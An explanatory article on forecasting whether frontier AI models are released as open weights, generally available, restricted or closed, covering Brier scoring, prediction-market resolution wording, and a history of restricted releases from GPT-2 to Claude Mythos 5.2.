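# Forecasting whether frontier AI models will be open, restricted or closed, and reading the markets that price it

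## The access tiers and how forecasts about them work

A frontier AI model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. When a developer finishes one, it has to decide who may use it. The developer can publish the weights, the trained numbers inside the model, so that anyone can run a copy. It can keep the weights and sell access through its own service, either to everyone or only to customers it has vetted. Or it can keep the model in-house. Governments sometimes intervene. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a tension between openness, which spreads power that a few large companies would otherwise hold, and closedness, which limits misuse.

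Forecasting the choice means putting a probability on each possible outcome. People do this on several websites for points, prizes or money. The probabilities mean little unless the outcomes have exact definitions.

### The four tiers

An access tier describes who can use a model and how. With open weights, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, sometimes under licence conditions, as with Meta's Llama 3.1. Under general availability, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model through the developer's service but cannot download it. Fable 5.2 is in this tier, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Under restricted access, only users whom the developer or a government has chosen or approved can use the model. Mythos 5.2 is restricted in this way, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing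 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A closed model is one that only its maker uses, such as Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced without giving outsiders access.

A jurisdictional restriction is a form of restricted access that depends on a user's country or nationality. For example, a company might sell a model at home but withhold it from foreign nationals.

These four tiers are a coarser version of a six-level scale by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Solaiman sorted the generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into levels running from fully closed to fully open. The table matches Solaiman's levels and examples to the four tiers.

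| Level on the gradient | What outsiders get | Example | Access tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Gopher | Closed |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 | Depends on the date |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney | General availability, or restricted if gated |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 | General availability, or restricted if gated |
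| Downloadable | The weights | OPT-175B | Open weights, or restricted if gated |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM | Open weights |

"Gated" in the last column means that only selected people get access. In Solaiman's scheme, a developer chooses whether to gate a model separately from the technical form of access (hosted, API or download), so a download can be gated. A gated download counts as restricted access because most people cannot get the file, but Solaiman considers such gates unreliable because researchers who have the weights can pass them to colleagues who do not. Staged release has its own level on the gradient, but it is better understood as a way of moving a model through the tiers than as a tier.

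### Two meanings of "open"

People call a model open when anyone can download its weights, but also when anyone can use it. Claude Fable 5.2 is open only in the second sense.

"Closed" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with published weights, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3, with two whose developers kept the weights, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It accurately labels the second pair "closed-weight". In casual use the label is shortened to "closed", which can mean either a product on general sale or a model that nobody outside the company has used. The paper also notes that the field has no consensus on what "open source" means, and a strict definition requires training data and code as well as weights.

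Confusion over what "open" means can change a forecast greatly. Suppose a forecaster gives a company's next model a 5% chance of open weights, a 70% chance of general availability, a 20% chance of restricted access and a 5% chance of staying closed. The probability that the model will be open is then 5% if "open" refers to weights and 75% if it refers to public use.

Markets use both meanings of "release". Struct, a tracker site that copies data from the exchange Polymarket, preserves the rules of a contract that ran to the end of 2025. It paid out only if OpenAI publicly released the weights of a reasoning model, or of a language model as advanced as GPT-3. Public access to ChatGPT, available since 2022, did not count. The same page, in a snapshot of 10 June 2026, lists a contract on whether a Claude Mythos model would "be released" by 9 June, with Yes at 100%. Anthropic had published no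 weights, so a trader who applied the first contract's definition to the second would have wrongly bet on No.

### Why the tiers are not a ladder

The access tiers don't fit neatly on a scale from closed to open, for several reasons. The most common is that models move between tiers.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, each larger than the last, so Solaiman classifies it as a staged release even though anyone can now download it. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, went from a hosted page to an API in seven months. Developers do not always decide which tier a model ends up in. Stability AI planned to host Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

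Access to Anthropic's most capable models both widened and narrowed in 2026. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. On 9 June, less than three months later according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to US government directives. A spring forecast of which tier Anthropic's best model would occupy "this summer" could therefore have been right or wrong depending on the day it was checked.

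Moving a model to open weights is also, for practical purposes, irreversible. A company can switch off a service in an afternoon, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Solaiman and colleagues list this loss of control among the reasons developers give for withholding weights.

A model can be generally available in one country and unavailable in another. It can also be in two tiers at once if it is released in different versions. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards and is available to all users, while Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted for approved users.

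Open weights don't necessarily give people more access than general availability. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3 needed roughly $256,000 worth of processors. Using GPT-4 in the same period required an account and $10 for each million tokens (word fragments) of input. Open weights allow things that no service does, such as unmonitored use and unlimited modification, but GPT-4 was much easier for most individuals to access.

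A usable forecast therefore has to fix a date, a place and a version along with the tier.

### Probabilities, base rates and the Brier score

A forecast over the tiers lists a probability for each possible outcome. Exactly one outcome must come true, so the probabilities add up to 100%, as the 5, 70, 20 and 5 above do. This condition would fail if the company released two versions of the model and the question did not say which one counts, because two outcomes could then come true together.

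Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given outcome. If developers restricted three of the last ten comparable models, the base rate for restricted access is 30%, which forecasters then adjust up or down based on news about the model at hand. Much of their effort goes into choosing the comparable cases, called the reference class, because a different ten models could easily give 10% or 60%.

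How good was the forecast? A single outcome says little, because something with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Over many questions, though, forecasters can keep score, and the standard method comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), squaring the gaps, adding them up, and averaging over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, for someone who was certain every time and always wrong. For the forecast of 5, 70, 20 and 5:

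- If the model becomes generally available: 0.05² + (0.70 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.135
- If access is restricted: 0.05² + 0.70² + (0.20 − 1)² + 0.05² = 1.135

A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each tier 25% would score 0.75 whichever tier turned out to be correct. The confident forecast scores far better than that if it is right and considerably worse if it is wrong.

A forecaster's score can be compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by answering 30% every time, which scores 0.42. The ten actual forecasts improved the score to 0.19, and the difference measures what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate. The same comparison applies to forecasts of AI releases, but it is harder to make because there are dozens of cases at best, while a weather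 bureau has thousands.

The score also has a property that made it attractive to Brier: exaggerating does not pay. For yes-or-no questions most people now use a simpler form, the squared gap on the Yes side alone, which is half of Brier's figure and runs from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster really believes and *q* the one they state. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

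The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore do best by stating their real belief, and one who rounds everything to 0 or 100% is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself".

Confusing the two meanings of "open" can worsen a forecaster's score. The forecaster from before gives open weights a 5% chance and public use of any kind 75%. If they answer 75% to a question that turns out to be about weights, and the developer doesn't release the weights, they score 0.5625. If they had read the rules and answered 5%, they would have scored 0.0025.

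The Brier score gives no credit for near misses. When a model ends up restricted, the score penalizes 30% placed on closed exactly as much as 30% placed on open weights. This would be a defect for ordered outcomes such as temperature bands or dates, but it matters less for access tiers, which have no clean order.

### Event contracts and the platforms that host forecasts

An event contract is a tradable claim that pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. Exchanges for these contracts are called prediction markets. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates them. Its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts the 2025 trading volume on markets registered with the agency at more than $25 billion.

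Each contract has a Yes side and a No side. *What is an Event Contract?*, from the exchange Kalshi, explains that traders bid from 1 to 99 cents, and a trade forms when a Yes bid and a No bid add up to a dollar. The trader who is right collects the dollar. In the example in Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, two people who both see a 60% chance of Yes trade at 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No.

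A contract that pays $1 with probability *p* is worth *p* dollars on average, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of roughly 60%. At that price, a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying Yes, and one who believes it is 50% expects to gain 10 cents by buying No at 40 cents. Purchases of Yes push the price up and purchases of No push it down, until it settles somewhere among the beliefs of the people willing to put money in. This makes the price a summary of traders' opinions, which can be wrong together. Some traders also buy as insurance and will pay more than they think a contract is worth, and prices have known biases. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* therefore goes too far when it concludes that prices "should reflect the true probabilities".

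Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so the percentage on the screen may not be a price at which anyone can trade. With a bid of 34 cents and an asking price of 40, the site shows 37%, but a buyer pays 40 cents. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which could be old.

When a market has several outcomes, such as one contract for each access tier, exactly one of them can pay. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that the outcome prices in such a market on Polymarket should therefore add up to $1, just as the probabilities in a forecast add up to 100%.

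Four platforms supply most of the public forecasts on AI releases, and two of them use real money. Kalshi is a regulated US exchange where traders buy and sell event contracts for dollars. Polymarket also uses real money, but its users trade directly with one another from their own cryptocurrency wallets, and software on a blockchain settles the trades. Manifold works like a market but uses mana, a play currency that can't be exchanged for cash. It ended a sweepstakes programme with cash prizes in February 2025, according to Ahmed's *Manifold Predictions Review*. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users instead of running a market, and some of its tournaments pay prizes for accuracy.

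The Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) is also an early example of the vocabulary problem. It covered several years in turn, and 126 people forecast on it. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the question for 2026, so that year has no right answer.

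## Writing a question that separates the tiers

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide which answer to a forecasting question is correct. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest a test credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant who read the question say definitively whether the criteria had come true? "Will the company's next model be open?" fails because the clairvoyant wouldn't know which model the writer had in mind, or whether access through a waitlist counts as open.

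### Which model counts

The easiest way to identify a model is by name, but the developer chooses the name and can change it late. Polymarket's rules for GPT-5.6, copied on Orrery's tracker page *GPT-5.6 released by July 10, 2026?* (2026), therefore also covered any direct successor to GPT-5.5. A GPT-5.7 would have counted but a GPT-6 would not, so the market would have resolved No if OpenAI had named the same model GPT-6.

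The same rules also counted small, cheap versions and specialised ones such as transcription models, so OpenAI could have triggered a Yes by releasing a speech-to-text tool. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures, and this looks like one. Polymarket had used stricter rules in December 2025 for a market on OpenAI's next "frontier model". According to Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?*, those rules excluded cheap and task-specific versions and required a model that OpenAI described as among its most capable or as a next-generation flagship.

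That definition depends on the company's choice of words, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against this. Metaculus is concerned that public figures will avoid saying something awkward. AI companies are more often too willing to make the statement, since they have a commercial reason to call a new model their most capable.

A question can also name a class of models. Struct has two versions of Polymarket's wording for Claude Mythos, which first came to public notice in a leak. *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 30, 2026?* required a model to carry the name "Claude Mythos" or be confirmed as the leaked one. *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* accepted a model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class". Fable 5 easily fits the second wording, but because it does not have Mythos in its name, it fits the first only if somebody confirms that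 it is the leaked model.

*Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) quotes two sets of Kalshi contracts offered at the same time, one on "a model called Mythos" and the other on any model in Anthropic's Mythos tier, including those branded Fable. Both required a public release. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations on 1 September 2026, only the contracts on the tier paid out.

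Writers can also set a minimum capability. The 2025 market on an OpenAI open-weight model set its floor at GPT-3, which was five years old by then, so the floor ruled out very little. The exclusions mattered much more. Struct's copy of the rules excluded speech models, specialised agents and multimodal models, including those that handle both images and text. By 2025 most flagship models could read images. On a literal reading, the market would have resolved No even if OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model for much of that year.

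Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* kept the GPT-3 floor but dropped the exclusions. A trader soon asked whether Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI had already published, counted. The reply was that reasoning models or language models "better than gpt3" did, which differs slightly from the wording in the written criteria, "at least as advanced".

Other floors are easier to measure. Manifold's *OpenAI releases open-source model exceeding 8B parameters by EOY2026?* required more than 8 billion parameters, which anyone can check once the file is public, although size is a poor guide to ability. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025) defined "powerful" by rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Unlike a fixed comparison with GPT-3, a rank gets harder to reach as competitors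 improve. But people can only vote on models they can try, so a closed model never appears on the leaderboard. Rank therefore works for a question about open weights, but not for one in which "closed" is a possible answer.

### Which tier, and who must have access

The writer next has to choose whether the question is about publishing the weights or about public use. The word "open" doesn't show which is meant, even with emphasis added. Manifold's 8-billion-parameter question requires a "genuinely open-source" model but waives the training code and data that a strict definition would require. Only the waiver makes it clear that weights are enough.

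The question also requires that people be able to get the model "without manual verification or screening". This clause is worth copying because it excludes gated downloads.

For hosted models, the hard part is deciding how much of the public must have access. Kalshi has a short template for AI models, *MODELRELEASE*, and a longer one for releases of any kind, *GENRELEASE*. The table compares both with Polymarket's GPT-5.6 rules. "Probably" and "unclear" mark cases the rules do not mention directly.

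| Who can use the model | Polymarket, GPT-5.6 | Kalshi, AI models | Kalshi, all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in an open beta | Counts | Probably counts | Does not count |
| People admitted from an open waitlist | Counts | Unclear | Probably does not count |
| Some paying subscribers | Probably counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Software developers only | Unclear | Unclear | Does not count |
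| Organisations the company has vetted | Does not count | Probably does not count | Does not count |

Polymarket's generous waitlist clause counts a release as long as anyone can join the waitlist and the company keeps admitting people, even though those still waiting have no access. Manifold's open-weight question was even looser, requiring only that a portion of the public had access by the deadline.

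### Where

Most of these rules don't specify a country. "The general public" could mean Americans, or people in every country where the company does business. The difference hardly mattered for years, but it matters if a government bars exports of a model or a company launches at home first. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, is one of the few writers to mention a place. His question about the lag between closed and open models, which Manifold copied, dates a closed-weight model's release from when it reaches "a broad audience (e.g., anyone in the US)". A model sold only in the United States would count under that wording. A model sold everywhere except the United States probably would too, since the phrase is only an example.

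### By when

Polymarket's contracts usually cover release "by" a date, while Kalshi's usually cover release "before" a date. If a company launches a model on the afternoon of 30 June, a contract for release by 30 June pays out and a contract for release before 30 June does not. The Kalshi contract that matches Polymarket's 30 June contract is the one labelled 1 July.

Both exchanges use Eastern Time, but OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, so a launch at 9:30 p.m. there counts as the next day under the contract. Tracker sites can also cause confusion about deadlines. Orrery's page for the GPT-5.6 contract listed it as resolving at midnight UTC at the start of 10 July, which is 8 p.m. Eastern on 9 July, 28 hours before the deadline in the rules.

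Kalshi's template for AI models also allows trading to continue until 10 a.m. on the date in the contract, even though only a release before that date counts. The outcome is therefore already fixed during the last ten hours of trading. The general template stops trading at 11:59 p.m. the night before and allows up to a week to establish what happened.

Getting the year wrong in a question can do more damage than getting the hour wrong. In March 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, would stop publishing the weights of its frontier models within 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a question on Manifold, *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?*. The question's window should have opened after Ball's 12 months were up, but it opened immediately. The question resolved Yes on 13 June, after DeepSeek had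 updated its R1 model, which did not test Ball's prediction. Mowshowitz admitted to "quite the 'off by one' error" and posted a new question with the window moved a year later.

### Who decides

Kalshi's template for AI models relies on the developer alone, while its general template has a ranked list of sources that starts with the releasing company and ends with outlets such as Ars Technica. For GPT-5.6, Polymarket used official information from OpenAI first and credible news reports as a check. Its 2025 open-weight market relied only on news reports. Trackers are unreliable here too. Orrery's summary box listed news reports as the primary source for GPT-5.6, although the rules further down the same page put OpenAI first.

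Some questions leave the decision to a person. A Manifold market on open-source AI depended on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, judged its superiority to be "decisively clear", so traders had to forecast his judgment as well as the technology. Metaculus reserves such decisions for its own administrators. It also asks question writers to consider whether they care about the source or the truth. If a company announces that a model is available to everyone but most people who try it get an error message, a question about the announcement and a question about access will have different answers. Polymarket anticipated that a model's name might appear on OpenAI's website by mistake, so it doesn't count a label unless the public can use the model.

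### Event or state

"Released by 30 June" and "available on 30 June" can resolve differently because a model can be withdrawn after its release. According to Hari, Fable 5 was suspended from 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, until 1 July. A question about Fable 5 would therefore resolve Yes on the first wording and No on the second.

The two probabilities are related by

P(available on a date) = P(released by that date) × P(still available on that date, if released).

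A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a model is released by the date, and a 95% chance that a released model is still available on that date, should answer 80% to the event question and 76% to the state question. People could ignore the chance of withdrawal when withdrawals were rare.

Event probabilities also can't fall as the deadline moves later, because any model released by June counts as released by July. State probabilities can fall at later dates. For example, the Metaculus series on whether there would be a frontier open-source model "on January 1" of successive years was about a state, so a Yes for one year could have been followed by a No for the next if the best open models had fallen behind.

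Kalshi's general template is unclear about whether a product that is released and then recalled still counts as released. It lists "Recall or withdrawal of the item after initial release" among things that are not official releases. This could mean that a recall is not itself a release, which is obvious, or that a recalled product no longer counts. The contract can settle soon after a release, before any recall.

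### What a "No" contains

Nearly all of these markets are yes-or-no questions about public access or published weights. This makes sense because a contract has two sides, an exchange can reuse one template by changing the company, model and date, and most traders want to know when they will get the new model. When an exchange offers more than two outcomes, they tend to be dates. *When will GPT-5.6 be released?* had a contract for each week and one for "Not released by June 28". The December 2025 frontier-model market had 24 contracts, almost all for single days.

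For anyone trying to forecast access tiers, the trouble is on the No side. GPT-5.6 could have failed to reach the public by the deadline because OpenAI gave it only to vetted customers, kept it in-house, finished it late or called it GPT-6. All four pay the same. Two forecasters might both say 70% Yes, with one putting 25 of the remaining 30 points on restricted access and the other putting 28 of them on an ordinary delay. They disagree about almost everything that matters for policy, and the market can't tell them apart. (The Yes side has a milder version of this problem, since a model with published weights is presumably available to the public too.)

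Mowshowitz's DeepSeek question came closer to separating the possibilities. It gave the company three months after a model's release to publish the weights, and it had separate conditions for Yes and No. Yes required a model that was plausibly at the frontier or that clearly advanced the best open weights, while No required only that DeepSeek withhold the weights of its best model. If DeepSeek published its best model's weights but the model fell short of the Yes standard, neither condition applied, and Mowshowitz would have settled the market at what he judged a fair price.

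### A question with five outcomes

The following draft keeps the fixed window and closes the gap. The dates are examples.

*Who will be able to use the developer's next frontier model 30 days after its announcement?*

- **Model:** the first general-purpose language model that the developer announces from January 1 to June 30, 2027, and that beats all its earlier announced models on most of the benchmarks for which the launch documents give both scores. The name does not matter.
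- **Check:** noon Eastern Time on the 30th day after the announcement.
- **Versions:** if the developer offers the same underlying model in several versions, the answer is the first row of the table that any of them satisfies. Smaller models do not count as versions.
- **Source:** the developer's website and documentation. If they are unclear, or users' experience contradicts them, reports from at least two major news organisations decide.

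| Outcome | Condition at the check | Typical market on public release |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download the weights without individual approval | Yes |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, in the developer's home country and in most other countries where it sells its models | Yes |
| Restricted access | Some outsiders can use the model, but neither condition above holds | No |
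| Closed | Nobody outside the developer can use the model | No |
| No announcement | The developer announces no qualifying model by June 30, 2027 | No |

Exactly one row must apply. The third column assumes that the developer withdraws nothing before the check. Fable 5 would have counted as generally available, because day 30 was 9 July and Anthropic had restored it by then. If the check had been after seven days, it would have counted as closed.

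The draft has weaknesses. A company that announces a model and ships it on day 40 gets the same answer as one that never ships it, and separating them would require a second check after six months. A powerful model that the company uses internally and never mentions counts as "no announcement", because no outside source could settle the question otherwise. The benchmark test also depends on scores that the developer selects, though it is still harder to manipulate than a test based on the word "frontier".

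Suppose anyone can join a waitlist on launch day, and half of those who join are still waiting on day 30. The draft question doesn't cover this case, because anyone can sign up but not everyone who signs up can use the model. It needs a sentence saying that a waitlist counts as general availability if everyone who joined in the first 14 days has access at the day-30 check. A slower waitlist counts as restricted access, and so does one from which the company chooses whom to admit. This rule is stricter than Polymarket's and takes some effort to verify, but an ordinary launch-week waitlist will usually have cleared by day 30.

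If a developer sells its other models in 150 countries and the new one in all but one of them, the new model is still generally available, unless the missing country is the developer's own. If it sells the new model only at home, the answer is restricted access, whereas Carlini's wording would have accepted a launch limited to the United States. Measuring against the developer's usual list of countries avoids counting places it never served. But the rule gives India and Iceland equal weight, so a forecaster who cares about one particular country should write a separate question about it.

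**A licence that bars large companies.** Meta's Llama licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the model. Under the draft, a model with this licence counts as open weights because anyone can download the file. Manifold's 2025 question also accepted commercial restrictions as long as users got all the weights, but a strict open-source definition would exclude such a model. To prevent disputes, the writer should state that licence conditions do not affect the outcome unless the developer has to approve each download.

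## Counting past restricted releases

A forecast about restricted access can start from models that developers announced but at first released only to selected people. These cases suggest how long everyone else tends to wait.

The table covers 14 such models. The wait starts on the day of the announcement and ends when anyone who signs up or pays can use the same model, or when anyone can download it. A plus sign marks a censored case, in which the wait had not ended by 5 December 2026, so only its minimum length is known. The last column shows how long the public waited for a safeguarded version, where 0 means one was already available or came out the same day.

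| Model | Announced, and who had access first | Stated concern | Same model opened to everyone | Days | Days to a safeguarded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | 14 Feb 2019: nobody, then research partners | Fake news, impersonation, spam | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 | None |
| GPT-3 (text) | 11 Jun 2020: private beta | Harms OpenAI could not foresee | 18 Nov 2021 | 525 | None |
| DALL·E 2 (images) | 6 Apr 2022: selected users | Harmful images | 28 Sep 2022 | 175 | None |
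| LLaMA (text) | 24 Feb 2023: approved researchers | Misuse | Never by Meta; leaked 3 Mar 2023 | 7, to the leak | None |
| Voice Engine (voice cloning) | 29 Mar 2024: a few partners | Impersonation | Not yet | 860+ | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026: about 50 organisations | Hacking | Not yet | 242+ | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Mid-Apr 2026: approved defenders | Hacking | Not yet | About 230+ | 0 |
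| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 30 Apr 2026: approved defenders | Hacking | Not yet | 219+ | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 Jun 2026: vetted partners | Hacking | Not yet | 179+ | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 Jun 2026: a few partners | Request from the US government | 9 Jul 2026 | 13 | None |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 7 Aug 2026: approved defenders | Hacking | Not yet | 120+ | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026: vetted organisations | Hacking, biology | Not yet | 95+ | 0 |
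| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026: selected organisations | Hacking | 4 Sep 2026 | 1 | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026: approved applicants | Hacking, biology | Not yet | 26+ | 0 |

The list is incomplete. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would also qualify, since only testers and artists could use it for most of 2024. GPT-6 Cyber is missing because OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, its programme for security customers, gives no launch date. Voice Engine's wait is measured up to 7 August, the date of the last entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists several new voice models but no public release of Voice Engine.

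### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The company published only a version about one-twelfth that size and withheld the training data and training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It had no evidence that anyone was doing this yet, and it called the decision an experiment.

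OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, starting with 355 million parameters in May, followed by 774 million in August and the full model in November. In May it also let selected partners study the bigger versions. The pauses gave OpenAI and its partners time to test whether the fears were justified. In a Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

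With the November release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But for nearly the whole period the public had only the smaller models, so the finding can't show whether the original fear was exaggerated or the delay helped.

The delay also became less useful over time. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own reproduction of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original two and a half months later. When outsiders can copy a model this cheaply, a forecaster should expect the restriction to be fairly short, whatever the developer intends.

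### From GPT-3 to Voice Engine

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. It ran the model on its own servers and let software developers connect to it, which let it cut off anyone who misused the model. Even so, it began with a private beta, explaining that it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology. It dropped the waitlist 525 days later, the longest completed wait in the table, and credited progress on safety.

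DALL·E 2 took 175 days to open to everyone, but access widened long before then. In July 2022 OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waitlist, and when it removed the waitlist in September, more than 1.5 million people were using the model. A table that gives only the date a model opened to everyone shows DALL·E 2 as equally restricted in April and in mid-September.

Meta's LLaMA was a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's code page. Meta sent takedown requests but defended its approach, and it kept approving researchers even though anyone could now find the files.

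Because of the leak, a question about who could get LLaMA should resolve as open weights from 3 March 2023, but a question about Meta's release policy should not. The calculations below count only what developers did, so LLaMA counts as a model whose release never widened. Leaks are mainly a risk for restricted downloads. Mythos and GPT-5.6 partners use those models through a service, so they have no file to pass on.

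Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. When OpenAI announced it in March 2024, a few partners had been testing it since late 2023. The company limited access because of the risk of impersonation, particularly in an election year, and left open whether it would release the tool widely. But the same model already produced the preset voices in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's public text-to-speech service. The public could therefore use the model but couldn't choose whose voice to copy, so the last column shows a zero.

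### Claude Mythos

The public learned about Mythos from a leaked draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and a misconfigured content management system. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, which preserves a market's rules, dates the leak to 26 March 2026. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early users.

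On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The company offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

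The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible first.

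Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but in the same announcement it gave the safe deployment of "Mythos-class models at scale" as its eventual goal. It said it still needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and promised to try them first on a less capable model. Mythos Preview was never released to the public, but a public model of the same class arrived 63 days after the announcement. A forecaster who read only the first statement might have expected a long restriction.

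That model was Fable 5. Anthropic launched it on 9 June as part of a split release, in which one underlying model comes in two versions. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards. The less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

The split depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When they block a request to Fable 5, the weaker model Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that at least 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data ran entirely on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, leaving a margin so that a user who tricks them slightly still gets nothing very dangerous. In the month before launch,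 Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Both could have contributed to the release, but the timing alone doesn't show how much each did.

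Three days after the launch, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Mythos 5 came back first. Fortune (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic give it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and Anthropic dates that approval to 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an additional classifier, which also flags harmless coding requests more often. In 17 days, Mythos 5 had gone from restricted to closed and back to restricted, with a new restriction by jurisdiction.

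Anthropic repeated the split with versions 5.1 and 5.2. It has also widened access to the restricted half, the Mythos models, from about 50 hand-picked organisations to any that qualify. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and organisations doing biomedical research can also apply. The table still shows "not yet" because it only records access for everyone.

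### OpenAI's restricted models in 2026

GPT-5.6 is the only model in the table that a developer restricted because a government asked. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI promised general availability "in the coming weeks" and objected to making such previews a long-term habit. The announcement is undated, but Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, reported it late on 26 June, California time. OpenAI's changelog records the public release on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes the review between the preview and the public release.

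GPT-6 Astra had the shortest wait. OpenAI had delayed the model in early August, after tests indicated it could reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to organisations in the Daybreak programme on 3 September, and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Notebookcheck reports that it reached subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan one day later, but only in the tools for longer jobs and for coding.

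A one-day gap could equally count as an ordinary rollout. Astra also resembles a split release, because the public version refuses advanced hacking tasks such as writing a working exploit. Fortune (2026) reports that only a small group of testers, including the US government, had access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities at launch.

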